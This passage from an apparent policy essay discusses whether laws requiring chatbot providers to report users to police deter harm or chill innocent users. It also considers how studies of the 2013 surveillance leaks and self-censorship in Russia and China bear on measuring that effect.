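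The law is also meant to deter some uses of chatbots. If the prospect of a warrant stops a man from using a chatbot to plan an attack on his ex-girlfriend, few people would object to that chilling effect. But such deterrence conflicts with the case for police referrals, which work only if dangerous people keep confiding in chatbots. Someone determined to do harm can switch to a model on his own computer, while a frightened person who wants help controlling violent thoughts may stop talking. Narrow rules that providers explain clearly should deter fewer innocent users than vague ones, because users wouldn't have to guess what triggers a report, but nobody seems to have tested this on chatbots.

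### Russia and China

Studies of the 2013 leaks are poor evidence of how people behave when they fear their own government. Marthews and Tucker included China, but Google was not one of the two most popular search engines there, and people who reached Google through a VPN were usually counted as users in another country. For users outside the United States, the leaks also concerned surveillance by a foreign government, which was unlikely to arrest them.

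The danger is more immediate in Russia, where deliberately opening extremist material online can bring a fine, and in China, where chatbot companies must report illegal activity. Self-censorship is probably more common in both countries. But a study like Penney's might find no change after a new revelation about surveillance, because people who have long assumed that the state is monitoring them may have stopped asking sensitive questions before the study's baseline period.

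Surveys have a related weakness, since someone who is afraid to ask Alice about a banned organisation may be just as afraid to tell a pollster so. Researchers could compare the questions that similar people put to a domestic chatbot and to an offline model, but collecting those questions would create another record that the police could seize.
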